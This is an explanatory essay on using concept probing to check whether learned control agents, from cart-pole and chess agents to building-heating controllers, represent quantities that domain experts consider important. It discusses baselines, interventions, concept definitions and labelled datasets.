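# Concept probing as a check on whether a learned control agent represents what domain experts know

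## What concept probing checks and where it came from

Concept probing examines what a trained neural network represents. Experts express a piece of what they know as a *concept*, a function that gives a value for every situation the network can meet, such as whether a king is in check or how fast a cart is moving. Researchers then fit a small model, the *probe*, to predict that value from the numbers inside the network. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the network represents the concept in a form the probe can read. The method comes from research on language and image models. For control agents, which observe an environment and choose actions in it, probing checks whether the agent represents the quantities that engineers consider essential, which test scores don't show.

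The cart-pole, a standard exercise in control engineering, shows why it is useful to check whether a learned controller represents what experts know. A cart runs on a rail with a pole hinged to it, and the controller has to swing the pole up and balance it by pushing the cart left or right. To an engineer, the quantities that matter are the cart's position, the pole's angle, and the velocity of each. The pole's velocity matters because an upright pole needs a hard push if it is swinging fast but none if it is at rest.

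Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, trained several kinds of controller on this task in simulation. One of them, TD-MPC2, contains a world model, a learned network that predicts how its internal state will change after an action. It solved the task from camera images. But when the researchers tried to read the velocities from its internal numbers, their error was about 11% of what guessing would give, against about 1% for a version that received the physical quantities directly. Its internal predictions ten steps ahead accounted for about 30% of the variance in what the network later computed from the real images, against 97% for the other version, and the reward revealed neither problem.

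Learned controllers already run industrial equipment. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials would adopt its reinforcement-learning controller at a chemical plant, after the controller had run a distillation column there for almost a year. The people who run such a column have firm views on which factors matter. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, lists temperature, feed composition and heat. Yokogawa's algorithm appears from its name to be kernel-based, so a method for layered neural networks would not work on it without changes. If a neural network did the same job, the plant's engineers would wonder whether it tracked feed composition at all.

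### Inside a learned agent

A reinforcement learning agent learns from numerical rewards it receives as it acts, rather than from examples of the right action. A training procedure adjusts the agent to collect more reward. The result is a *policy*, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Many agents also compute a *value estimate*, a forecast of how much reward they will collect from the present situation onward.

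One example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) describe its network in detail in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. The position enters as a grid of numbers and passes through 20 *layers*, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its *activations*, and AlphaZero has 16,384 of them per layer. After the last layer, one branch of the network gives a probability for every move (the policy) and another gives the expected result of the game (the value estimate). Training ran for a million steps. The researchers saved copies of the network along the way, called *checkpoints*, and used them to see when a concept became readable from the activations.

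None of the 16,384 activations comes with a label, so researchers use concepts and probes to interpret them. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function from the network's input to a number. Some of their concepts are binary, such as one that gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others are continuous, such as "mobility", which scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. In control, "foot in contact with the ground" is binary and the angular velocity of a pole is continuous.

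The definition of a concept has to be slightly wider for control than for chess. A chess position contains everything a chess concept depends on, but a single camera image does not determine a pole's velocity. A concept for a control agent therefore has to be a function of the environment's full state, or of a stretch of history, whether or not any sensor measures it.

The probe is usually as simple as possible, often just a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with weights fitted on labelled examples while the network stays frozen. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, which take readings without influencing it.

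Probes are kept simple because a powerful enough probe could work out the concept by itself. A network cannot add information to its input, so whatever a probe reads from the activations was already present in the observations. The layers can, however, rearrange that information so that it is easy to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of the same image's raw bytes. The bytes hold at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the picture. A weighted sum can do little computing of its own, so when it succeeds, the network has done most of the computation.

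### From image classifiers to control

Language researchers used probes slightly before Alain and Bengio. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the approach to two papers from 2015, in which researchers trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model). Alain and Bengio applied the idea to the layers of image classifiers. Their probes predicted the same set of labels as the network, and in ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the last layer they measured. They noted that one could also fit probes to a different set of labels, which is what domain experts need in order to test for their own concepts.

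*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) lets users define a concept with examples, such as thirty pictures of striped things, instead of a formula. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's activations for these examples from its activations for random pictures. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is called the "concept activation vector". The method then measures how much the network's output changes when the activations move slightly in that direction.

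The researchers also compared the results with what a specialist knew. One network graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. At the most severe grade, the concepts that mattered were the ones doctors use. At the mild grade, the network's output responded strongly to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell it to give those aneurysms less weight.

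Image networks learn from pictures that people have labelled, so finding human concepts in them is perhaps unsurprising. AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, without human games, so human training data cannot explain any human concepts found in it. McGrath and colleagues probed it for many chess concepts, writing 116 themselves and taking the rest from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. They could read many of these concepts from the network's activations, but not all.

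Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) brought the method to control engineers in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, a paper submitted to IFAC, the International Federation of Automatic Control. They demonstrated it on two small chess agents, for boards of 4x5 and 6x6 squares, which a research group without DeepMind's computing resources could train. They argue that reinforcement learning is attractive because most real control environments are hard to model fully and the agent gathers its own experience, but that nobody can read the resulting policy. They add that people often have domain knowledge about such environments, and that a probe can show whether the agent's representations align with this knowledge without changing how the agent learns.

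They named classical control problems as an important next step. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider have since taken that step, at least in simulation, using the cart-pole, a standard classical control problem.

### Four things that "it understands" can mean

Hammersborg and Strümke write about investigating how a learned agent "understands its environment". Even the more modest word "represents" has several meanings. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) reviewed how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use it. Some researchers mean only that an internal state carries information. In that sense, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Others require the information to be in a form the system could use, or require the system to actually use it. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) divide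 understanding into levels by how a model organises what it has learned, from single concepts to tracking a changing world to compact principles.

For checking a controller it is more practical to divide the claim by what an engineer would have to show:

1. The concept is decodable: a probe predicts it well from the agent's activations.
2. Training made it decodable.
3. The agent uses it in choosing actions.
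4. The agent uses it as human experts do, in new conditions as well as familiar ones.

Supporting Claim 1 requires labelled examples, a probe, and a good score on held-out data, meaning examples not used to fit the probe. The same probe should fail when the labels are random; otherwise it may be memorising. Even then, McGrath and colleagues point out that no score between 0 and 1 marks the point where a concept becomes present. The probe may also be detecting a confounder, something that varies together with the concept. If the pole in the recorded runs always swings fastest at the bottom, a probe can estimate its speed fairly well from the angle alone. A low score is ambiguous too, because the network may encode the concept in a form too complex for a weighted sum to recover.

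Claim 2 needs a baseline, which is the same probe's score on the raw inputs or on an untrained copy of the network. Untrained networks can do surprisingly well. Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before any training and found that its random layers alone reduced the error from 8% to 2%. Hammersborg and Strümke found a similar effect in their 6x6 chess agent, where probes could detect a material advantage and a threat of checkmate at the very start of training, so anyone who probed only the trained agent would have attributed both to learning.

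Even if the score beats the baseline, the agent may not use the concept. Belinkov describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which the training data held a linguistic property constant, so it could not help with the task. Probes learned to predict the property anyway. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite a parallel from human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

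Testing claim 3 requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the activations, the inputs or the training data to see whether behaviour changes. If an engineer alters the activations that encode the pole's velocity and the controller pushes exactly as before, the policy either ignores velocity or gets it from somewhere else in the network.

Some philosophical work sets a similar standard for "representation". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires that the activations carry information about a property, that the model use this information for its task, and that the activations be able to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses similar criteria by Harding, who holds that misrepresentation should explain a system's failures as representation explains its successes. The paper argues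 that misrepresentation need not be part of the definition. Under either definition, the idea of misrepresentation is useful to engineers. For example, if a vehicle brakes late because its controller's activations encode too low a speed, an engineer can locate that fault.

Claim 4 is harder still, because a change in behaviour shows that the concept matters to the policy but not what the policy does with it. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role, using an example from zebra finches. Silencing a certain brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, which makes the region look indispensable, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted the song by upsetting other circuits downstream.

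Evidence for claim 4 has to start from predictions, made before the test, that follow from the experts' account of what the concept is for. On the cart-pole, changing the activations to encode a faster fall to the left should make the controller push the cart further to the left, even with a longer or heavier pole. The eye-disease network would pass a test of claim 3, as far as a sensitivity measure can settle it, but fail claim 4, because its output depended on the aneurysms at a grade where doctors would give them less weight. Human players treat a material advantage as a sign of who will win, but Hammersborg and Strümke say they cannot guarantee that their agents make that connection.

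Evidence for claims 3 and 4 is much rarer than evidence from behaviour, at least for language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates evidence about what a model does, what its activations encode, and whether it causally uses what they encode, and finds that behavioural evidence dominates for every capability surveyed. The effort required is probably part of the reason. A probe needs only recorded activations and labels, while an intervention needs a running agent and a way to change one thing without changing anything else.

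Each claim is stronger than the last, but an agent can satisfy a later one without satisfying an earlier one. If the cart-pole controller has a sensor that reports velocity directly, a probe may well read velocity from the network before any training. Claim 2 then fails, even though the trained policy may depend on velocity at every step. An engineer who finds that the probe does no better on the trained network than on the untrained one therefore still has reason to run the intervention.

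## Deciding whether the check suits a control task

In their chess paper, Hammersborg and Strümke list three requirements for concept probing: a concept that a program can compute, an efficient simulator, and samples that resemble what the agent will meet in use. They also conclude that, for control in general, probing is "particularly useful for problems where modelling the environment is challenging". That would make the best candidates plants and buildings for which nobody can write accurate equations, but these may well meet none of the three requirements.

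### What "hard to model" means for the labels

One argument for the claim is that many learned agents have no explicit model to inspect. The usual advanced controller for a building is model predictive control (MPC), which uses a mathematical model of the building to predict the results of its actions and choose the best ones. An engineer who distrusts the controller can look up the heat capacity in the model and compare it with the building's drawings. A *model-free* agent learns what to do without learning an explicit model of its environment, so the engineer has no such value to look up.

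A model-free agent has no learned model of its environment, but its activations may still contain something similar. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), linear probes recovered plans from an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. The probes predicted which squares the agent would step on later and which way it would push the boxes. If an agent does have a learned model, engineers should test the model's predictions directly, because probes can miss faults in it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider constructed a case in which probes recovered a cart-pole's state perfectly while the model's predictions were wrong.

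Experts also know a good deal about environments they cannot model. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane on the cooling plants of a university campus and a large commercial building. The team had no accurate simulator of the plants. The facility managers could easily tell whether a particular situation broke a constraint, but found it very difficult to list every constraint in advance. After many discussions, the team had 59 constraints on the agent's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. A single fact of this kind is enough to define a concept, even when the experts' knowledge is too incomplete to build a simulator from.

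The main objection is that labelled data may be too scarce. Hammersborg and Strümke generated 500,000 labelled positions for each chess concept. Each cooling plant produced about 300 samples a day, so collecting that many from one plant would take about four and a half years, and readings taken five minutes apart are far from independent. A probe on a small layer needs fewer examples, but the plant's records also lack variety because its existing controller followed fixed rules and often repeated the same actions.

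The chess experiments don't settle the matter, because chess is hard to model only in the sense that it has too many positions to search. Its rules fit in a short program, which can label any position almost instantly. A chiller plant is hard for a different reason, and a building whose walls store unmeasured heat for yet another. The source of labels depends on the kind of difficulty:

| What is hard | Example | Where labels can come from | How far the check can go |
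|---|---|---|---|
| The dynamics are unknown or too costly to compute | A chiller plant without a simulator | Sensor logs, including later measurements; experts' judgements of recorded situations | A few concepts, in conditions that the logs cover |
| Important variables are hidden | Heat stored in a building's walls | A simulator that includes the variable; extra sensors in a test rig or test building | Many concepts in simulation; on the real system, only those that extra sensors can confirm |
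| The rules are known but there are too many states to search | Chess | A program that computes the concept from the state | Any concept that experts can program, with as many examples as the probe needs |

Engineers can label concepts about the future by measuring the outcome later. For example, they can label "the chilled water will exceed its limit within an hour" once the hour has passed. The label depends on what the controller did during that hour, so they have to collect such labels again if they change the policy. Expert annotation suits the facility managers, who could judge situations more easily than write rules. It resembles the approach of Kim and colleagues, whose users defined a concept by supplying example pictures. However, a manager will label hundreds of situations rather than hundreds of thousands.

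A *hidden variable* is a quantity that matters for control but that the agent's sensors do not measure directly. If nobody can measure it, engineers may be able to estimate it from equations. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Dynamic Process Operations with Limited Physical Knowledge* (2024) investigates whether this is possible when they know only some of the equations that govern a process. If the probe's labels are estimates from the same sensors that feed the agent, a successful probe shows that the network agrees with the estimator, but both could be wrong.

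The objection about labels is weaker for agents that learned in a simulator, because the simulator's internal variables can serve as labels. In *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, Boitel and Zhang (2026) point out that model predictive control depends on models explicitly, while reinforcement learning depends on them implicitly through its training environments.

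Such a simulator doesn't have to model the site accurately. In *domain randomisation*, researchers train the agent on many simulated environments with different parameters so that it can cope with a real one it wasn't trained on. Every simulated building has a known heat capacity, even if none of them matches the real building. Hammersborg and Strümke's claim seems most convincing here, where nobody has a good model of the site but a family of rough models can supply the labels. The claim is much weaker for a plant with no simulator.

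### What has to be in place

Before choosing concepts, engineers should check that the task meets five conditions.

- **Access to the activations.** A supplier may deliver the controller as a sealed product. Even with full access, someone has to decide which network to probe. The cooling agent of Luo and colleagues had no policy network. At each step a group of networks predicted energy use and constraint values for a large set of candidate actions, and a search procedure picked one. Probes on those networks would show what the predictions draw on, which is only part of how the agent chooses.
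- **Competent performance.** Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, studied a controller for a factory's air compressors. In the trained agent, system pressure had the most influence on the output. After only five training iterations the most influential input was the current load of one compressor, which the researchers put down to noise or the network's random starting values. If a weak agent lacks a concept, it may just need more training. If a strong agent lacks it, the experts may have overrated the concept. Early checkpoints are still worth probing as baselines.
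- **A concept that someone can compute or label.** "The plant is running smoothly" won't do until an expert can say, for a given record, whether it was.
- **Data that resemble deployment.** In the cooling plants, temperature sensors drifted over time and jumped when technicians recalibrated them, and chillers lost efficiency as dirt and scale built up. A probe fitted to one season's activations could fail in the next even if the agent represents the concept as well as before.
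- **A concept that is not already an input.** As with a cart-pole controller that has a velocity sensor, a high score would reveal little about learning. The same goes for simple sums of inputs, such as the gap between the room temperature and its upper limit.

### A worked example: heat stored in a building

Boitel and Zhang's controller, NOMAD-RL, heats a building by adjusting a thermostat. It receives the room temperature, power consumption, comfort limits, outdoor conditions, occupancy, electricity price, time and short-term forecasts. It does not receive the temperature of the walls, floors and furniture, which store heat. Suppose two rooms are both at 20°C, but one is surrounded by warm concrete and the other by cold concrete. If the heating stops, the room with cold concrete cools faster. To decide whether to switch the heating off when electricity is expensive, a controller has to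 tell these rooms apart, although the thermometer reads the same in both.

A sequence of readings can separate them where a single reading cannot, so NOMAD-RL uses a *recurrent* network, which carries some of its activations from one time step to the next as a memory. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) explains the usual theory that a recurrent policy's memory approximates a belief about the hidden state.

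Boitel and Zhang report costs but no probes, so whether this theory holds for their controller is an open question. In a simulated building whose parameters differed from the standard ones, NOMAD-RL cost 60.1% less than a fixed thermostat setting and 51.4% less than a recurrent policy trained on a single building, but 46.6% more than MPC with an exact model of the building. These results could come from a policy that identifies what kind of building it is in, or from one with a single cautious strategy that does reasonably well in most buildings. An engineer couldn't tell which from the costs alone, and would care because the cautious strategy might fail in an unusually heavy or light building.

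Concept probing could help to separate them. The following is a proposed use of the method, based on the simulator that Boitel and Zhang describe. That simulator treats a building as a network of heat stores connected by thermal resistances. It has 25 parameters, which the training procedure changes at the start of every episode and withholds from the policy. Suitable concepts would include:

- the temperature of the building's internal mass, which the simulator can record at every time step;
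- the heat capacity of that mass, which is one of the 25 parameters and stays constant within an episode;
- the effective area through which the sun heats the room, also a parameter;
- whether the room would stay comfortable for two hours with the heating off.

To label the last concept, engineers would copy the simulator's state, turn the heating off in the copy and run it forward for two hours. This concept may be the most useful of the four, because it corresponds to a decision the controller has to make. Outdoor temperature, occupancy and price would be poor concepts to probe for, since the policy receives them directly.

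The engineers would run the frozen policy in many newly sampled buildings and record its memory activations. They would fit the probes on some buildings and score them on others. If they split the data by time step instead, the same building would appear in both the fitting and scoring data, and a probe could learn to recognise individual buildings and recall their heat capacities.

The choice of baseline matters a lot here. Gokhale, Claessens and Develder (2022), in *PhysQ*, use a simple building model that shows why. In their model, the next room temperature is a weighted sum of the present room temperature, the temperature of the building's mass, the heating and the outdoor temperature:

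T_room(next) = a·T_room + b·T_mass + c·heating + d·T_outdoor

Rearranging this gives the hidden temperature:

T_mass = (T_room(next) − a·T_room − c·heating − d·T_outdoor) / b

In one building, a, b, c and d are fixed, so a linear probe on the raw sensor history could recover the previous step's mass temperature without the policy. Decoding it from the policy's memory would therefore mean little. Across many buildings the coefficients vary, and no single weighted sum of past readings is exact. If a probe on the memory does clearly better in unfamiliar buildings than the same probe on a window of past readings, the network has probably adapted its estimate to the building. An untrained recurrent network is a second baseline, because its activations also mix past readings. NOMAD-RL's simulator is more complicated than this equation, but the same reasoning applies.

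Another test is whether the probe's accuracy rises during an episode. At the start, the policy has seen nothing that would reveal the building's heat capacity, so the probe should do no better than guessing. It should then improve as the building warms and cools. The nearest precedent is OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), in which probes on a recurrent policy predicted whether the cube was larger than average. Their accuracy rose from near chance to over 80%. For the cube's mass, accuracy reached only 50–60%, where guessing gives 50%.

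The policy trained on a single building is a useful comparison because its training never required it to tell buildings apart. If heat capacity could be decoded just as well from its memory as from NOMAD-RL's, that would count against the idea that NOMAD-RL does better because it identifies the building.

Engineers could put temperature sensors into the walls and floors of a real test building to see whether the probe for mass temperature still works. Validating the probe for heat capacity would take many instrumented buildings, or at least several with very different construction, because each building has only one heat capacity.

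### What other checks show and cost

Published examples of concept probing on building, power-grid or process controllers are hard to find. Researchers in these fields have used other checks, some of which take less effort or provide stronger guarantees.

For a plant without a simulator, Luo and colleagues' tests are a sensible place to start. Their networks often ignored the proposed action and predicted energy use from the plant's condition alone. Ordinary prediction error did not expose this because the actions in the records hardly varied. The team used domain knowledge and past data to work out how predicted energy use ought to change if, for example, a chiller's temperature setting moved by half a degree Fahrenheit. They compared the networks' responses with these expectations and used the results to choose a better network design. The tests took expert time but needed no labels for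 hidden variables. They check only the responses that someone thought to specify, and a network can respond correctly without representing the reason. The resulting agent saved 9% and 13% of energy at the two sites, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these were field experiments and not a lasting rollout.

*Feature attribution* estimates how much each input contributes to the output. Bezold and colleagues applied two forms of it to their compressor controller. They also varied the demand forecast while holding the pressure fixed to see how the commands changed. Pressure and the nearest demand forecast generally mattered most, as an engineer would expect. Feature attribution needs no concept labels and little computing, so it is easy to run before probing. But it assigns importance only to inputs. On the heating controller, it could show that recent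 room temperatures affect the thermostat setting, without showing whether the memory contains an estimate of the heat in the walls.

*Distillation* trains a simpler model to copy the agent. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a decision tree to copy a neural network that reroutes power through a simulated grid of 14 substations. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow, and theirs had 100 possible endpoints. It chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states and kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 37 for the network.

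However, the tree is a poor guide to what the network represents. The researchers shuffled the inputs to see which ones mattered and found that the network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree depended mainly on how the substations were connected. High agreement between the two was possible partly because the network used a few actions very often. An operator who can deploy the tree may not need to understand the network, but one who keeps the network would get the wrong idea of how it works from the tree.

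Decision trees also allow some guarantees. An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, derived trees from a learned model of a building's thermal behaviour and checked every path through them. The temperature setting had to be below the room temperature whenever the room was too warm, and above it whenever the room was too cold. The tree for Pittsburgh passed. In the tree for Tucson, 88 of the 1,646 endpoints broke the rule for cold rooms, and the checking algorithm changed their settings to the middle of the comfort range.

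After that, the direction of the response was certain in every uncomfortable state, which no probe could establish. The probability that a comfortable room would stay comfortable was only estimated, at about 95%, and the estimate relied on the learned thermal model. Generating enough examples for a good tree took only about 28 minutes. The larger drawback is that the tree has to replace the original controller, so this approach doesn't help someone who wants to know about a network already in service.

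PhysQ builds the hidden variable into the network, so there is no need to search for it. Gokhale and colleagues trained one part of the network to estimate the mass temperature from recent observations, and penalized estimates that departed from the building equations. A separate part used the estimate to choose when to heat. In simulation, PhysQ saved about 9% compared with a simple thermostat rule and learned from less data than similar agents without the physics.

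Building an estimate of the mass temperature into the agent requires access to its training and roughly correct equations. When the researchers substituted a false equation, in which the mass temperature rose and fell in step with the room temperature, performance got worse. The test was also about as favourable as possible, because the simulated building had the same two-temperature structure as the equations. In a real building with more complicated heat storage, engineers would still have to compare the built-in estimate with measured wall temperatures.

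## Turning domain knowledge into labelled concepts

To probe an agent, engineers need a list of concepts and a dataset that labels each example with the value of every concept. Their choice of concepts and dataset can determine the result.

### Writing a concept as a function

In chess, programmers had already turned much of what players know into code. Stockfish 8 evaluates a position by scoring its features separately, and McGrath and colleagues used the functions that compute these scores as concepts. There are thirteen basic ones, including king safety, threats, passed pawns and the total evaluation. Each has versions for White, Black and the difference between them, and for different phases of the game. They chose this old version because a book had already compared AlphaZero with it.

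Most of the 116 concepts they wrote themselves are narrower. Their "knight fork" concept is true if an unpinned knight attacks two pieces of higher value. Someone explaining forks to a beginner would probably leave out the condition about pins, but a program needs it.

Loose definitions cause confusion. Hammersborg and Strümke define the concept "has_mate_threat" as checkmate being available, but in the captions to their results they describe it as whether the opponent could checkmate the player in one move. The first is an opportunity and the second a danger, and a network could easily represent one better than the other.

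Control concepts can be binary, continuous or categorical (one of several named values). The thresholds in these examples are only illustrative:

| Concept | Kind | A definition that a program can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Foot contact | Binary | 1 if the vertical force between foot and ground exceeds 5 newtons, otherwise 0 |
| Floor friction | Continuous | The friction coefficient between foot and floor |
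| Distance to a constraint | Continuous | The temperature limit minus the present temperature; negative once the plant breaks the limit |
| Time to collision | Continuous | The gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed, with a maximum of 10 seconds |
| Next foot to land | Categorical | Left, right, or neither within half a second |

Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, should be capped at a maximum because it becomes enormous when the gap is barely closing, and a few such values would dominate the fit. The program should also return the maximum when the gap isn't closing at all. Alternatively, the program can divide the closing speed by the gap, which gives a value near zero for a safe car and a large value for a car in danger.

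Engineers can also use thresholds to turn a continuous quantity into binary concepts. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) did this for several simulated tasks in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*. They described the cart-pole with twelve yes-or-no concepts, using two thresholds each for the cart's position and the pole's angle, and four for each velocity. For a simulated diabetes patient, they set thresholds by hand on six quantities derived from blood glucose, its recent trend, food and past insulin doses. A threshold makes sense where experts would act differently on either side of it. Elsewhere it discards information, so a probe can get "the pole leans more than 5 degrees" right even if the network doesn't distinguish 6 degrees from 30.

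A concept about the near future has to specify whose behaviour it assumes. McGrath and colleagues used one concept for whether a player can capture a piece on a certain square, which follows from the rules. They used another for whether a capture on that square happened on the next move of the recorded game, which depends on the human player's choice.

The same difference matters a lot for a car. Time to collision assumes that both cars hold their speed, so it depends only on the present state. A label taken from a recording, such as "the cars will collide within three seconds", also depends on whether the driver brakes. A competent agent brakes, so this label would be 0 at nearly all of its most dangerous moments. To find out whether the agent represents danger, engineers should use time to collision instead.

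Labels based on what the agent went on to do are better for studying its plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* gave each square of the Sokoban board one of five labels: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, or "never". Because these labels depend on the agent's behaviour, every checkpoint probed required newly generated data.

### Choosing concepts

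Experts can usually name far more quantities than anyone has time to label. Raman and colleagues propose choosing concepts that are *decision-relevant*, meaning that leaving one out would merge states that need different actions. They developed this criterion for agents that choose actions using only a short list of human-readable concepts.

Their example has four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and it earns a reward only in states 1 and 3. It should therefore stay in odd states and leave even ones, so the concept "the number is even" is all it needs. The concept "the number is divisible by three" separates state 3 from the others but doesn't distinguish between 1, 2 and 4. An agent with only this concept has to do the same thing in all three, although it should stay in state 1 and leave the other two. It collects 9.1 units of reward instead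 of 9.5.

To make this precise, let Q(s, a) be the future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. The distance between two states is the largest difference that any action makes:

D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

Let ε be the largest distance between any two states that have the same concept values. An agent that sees only the concepts loses at most 2ε/(1−γ)² compared with the best possible policy. Here γ is the *discount factor*, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000 times ε. This is far too loose to predict performance, but a smaller ε is still a reason to prefer one set of concepts over another.

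Raman and colleagues built a selection algorithm on these distances. With exact concept values, it beat three simpler methods in four of five tasks and did poorly in the fifth, the video game Pong. In a grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, the algorithm chose on average three of the four concepts about which way the agent was facing, and none of the five about the key's horizontal position.

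Engineers need to adapt their method before using it for probing. Q should come from a source other than the agent under test, such as a trusted controller with access to the full state. If a plant controller's network ignores feed composition, its value estimates will be the same for states that differ only in feed composition. The concept would then look irrelevant and be dropped from the list, even though it is the one the engineers should test for. Experts can also apply the idea without a formula by describing two situations that look alike but call for different actions, such as the two rooms at 20°C, one surrounded by warm concrete and the other by cold.

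Second, a list for probing should keep some redundant concepts, because nobody knows in advance which of them the agent represents. For example, the gap to the car ahead and the time to collision determine the closing speed, so a method looking for the shortest list would drop one of the three.

Engineers should also add concepts that they expect to be irrelevant. If a cart-pole controller sees the cart through a camera, one could be the position of a shadow drifting across the background. The shadow should be about as visible as the pole and vary about as much. If a probe can read the shadow's position as accurately as the pole's angle, the network may simply be passing most of the image along, and the good score for the angle is weaker evidence that training selected what matters. Random labels can't reveal this, because they test whether the probe is memorising.

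Experts should also name *rival concepts*, which are easy to confuse with the target. The Sokoban researchers tested several. One was whether the agent would step onto a square again, from any direction. Probes scored only slightly higher on this than on the full concept, which suggests that the activations also encode the direction. Another was the direction in which the agent would leave the square, and small probes did moderately worse on it.

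The most informative rival concept was the action the agent would take from one to ten steps ahead. Probes for these actions did only slightly better than probes on the raw observation, even though they had 64 times as many weights as the small probes that worked well for individual squares. The researchers therefore rejected the hypothesis that the agent plans by storing a list of its next moves.

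A comparison like this works only if the data include cases where the competing concepts, here time to collision and gap, vary independently. At a gap of 30 metres, the time to collision is 3 seconds if the closing speed is 10 metres per second, and 15 seconds if it is 2. At 60 metres and 20 metres per second, it is again 3 seconds. If every recorded car closes in at about the same speed, a probe can predict time to collision from the gap alone.

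### Composite and subjective concepts

Stockfish's "threats" score combines the values it assigns to several things, including undefended pieces and pawns that can safely advance to attack something more valuable. McGrath and colleagues' probes predicted this score relatively poorly from AlphaZero's activations, though they accurately detected some specific threats, such as whether the player can capture the opponent's queen. They suggest that AlphaZero may value threats differently from Stockfish. Alternatively, the information may be spread over many activations, and their fitting method penalised probes for using many at once.

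A low score could also mean that the network lacks some of the parts. A small calculation shows why the composite score can't settle this. Suppose an expert rates the danger on a road as 2a + b, where a reflects the closing speed and b how slippery the road is. Suppose also that a and b vary equally and independently. A linear probe with plenty of data would then explain these shares of the variance (r²):

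| What the activations encode | Danger (2a + b) | Closing speed (a) | Slipperiness (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a only | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The single sum 3a + 4b | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| a and b separately | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first agent has no information about the road surface. The second combines both parts but gives the surface more weight than the expert does. A probe for danger scores the same on both agents, and only probes for the separate parts can distinguish them. Engineers should therefore probe the parts as well as the composite concept.

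The last row shows how a high score can mislead. If the network keeps the parts separate, the probe can supply the expert's weights itself and score perfectly, even if the policy doesn't use information about the road surface.

Separating the parts of an evaluation doesn't remove the subjectivity. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of Stockfish 8 as the standard was arbitrary, since other engines, other versions of Stockfish and individual grandmasters would evaluate positions somewhat differently. They probed for both a simple piece count (1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen) and Stockfish's material score, which also accounts for where the pieces stand.

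When the labels are human judgements, two experts should label some of the same records independently. If they agree on only 80% of cases, a probe that matches one expert 80% of the time does as well as the other expert, and its remaining errors are weak evidence about the agent.

### Recorded games, self-play and constructed examples

McGrath and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 games from ChessBase, an archive of human games. They computed the concepts for every position and removed duplicates. For each continuous concept, they drew 100,000 positions to fit the probes, 30,000 to tune them and 30,000 to test them. For binary concepts, they kept equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left only about 50,000 positions for fitting the rarest concept.

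Using the same human games for every checkpoint meant that a change in a probe's score had to come from the network, not from a change in the positions. The drawback is that people reach different positions from those AlphaZero reaches when it plays itself. If a probe relies on a confounder that is present throughout human games, a test set drawn from the same games won't expose it.

No such archive exists for small boards, so Hammersborg and Strümke had their saved checkpoints play one another. They added noise to the move choices, sampled 10% of the positions, and continued until they had 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples of each concept. This let them collect enough examples of even rare concepts. Using many different checkpoints also kept the dataset from favouring the models they were testing.

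However, weak and noisy players reach positions that a competent player would rarely see. The checkpoints may also share blind spots, and the dataset won't include a kind of attack that none of them tries. Games on a 4x5 board probably repeat many positions, and Hammersborg and Strümke don't mention removing duplicates.

In control, the nearest equivalent of the human games is a plant's operating log, and self-play corresponds to running the agent in a simulator. The log has real sensor readings, but they reflect how the old controller ran the plant. Simulation can produce any amount of data, though with errors that the log doesn't have. Engineers who have both can fit a probe on one and test it on the other. If the probe still works, it is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of either source.

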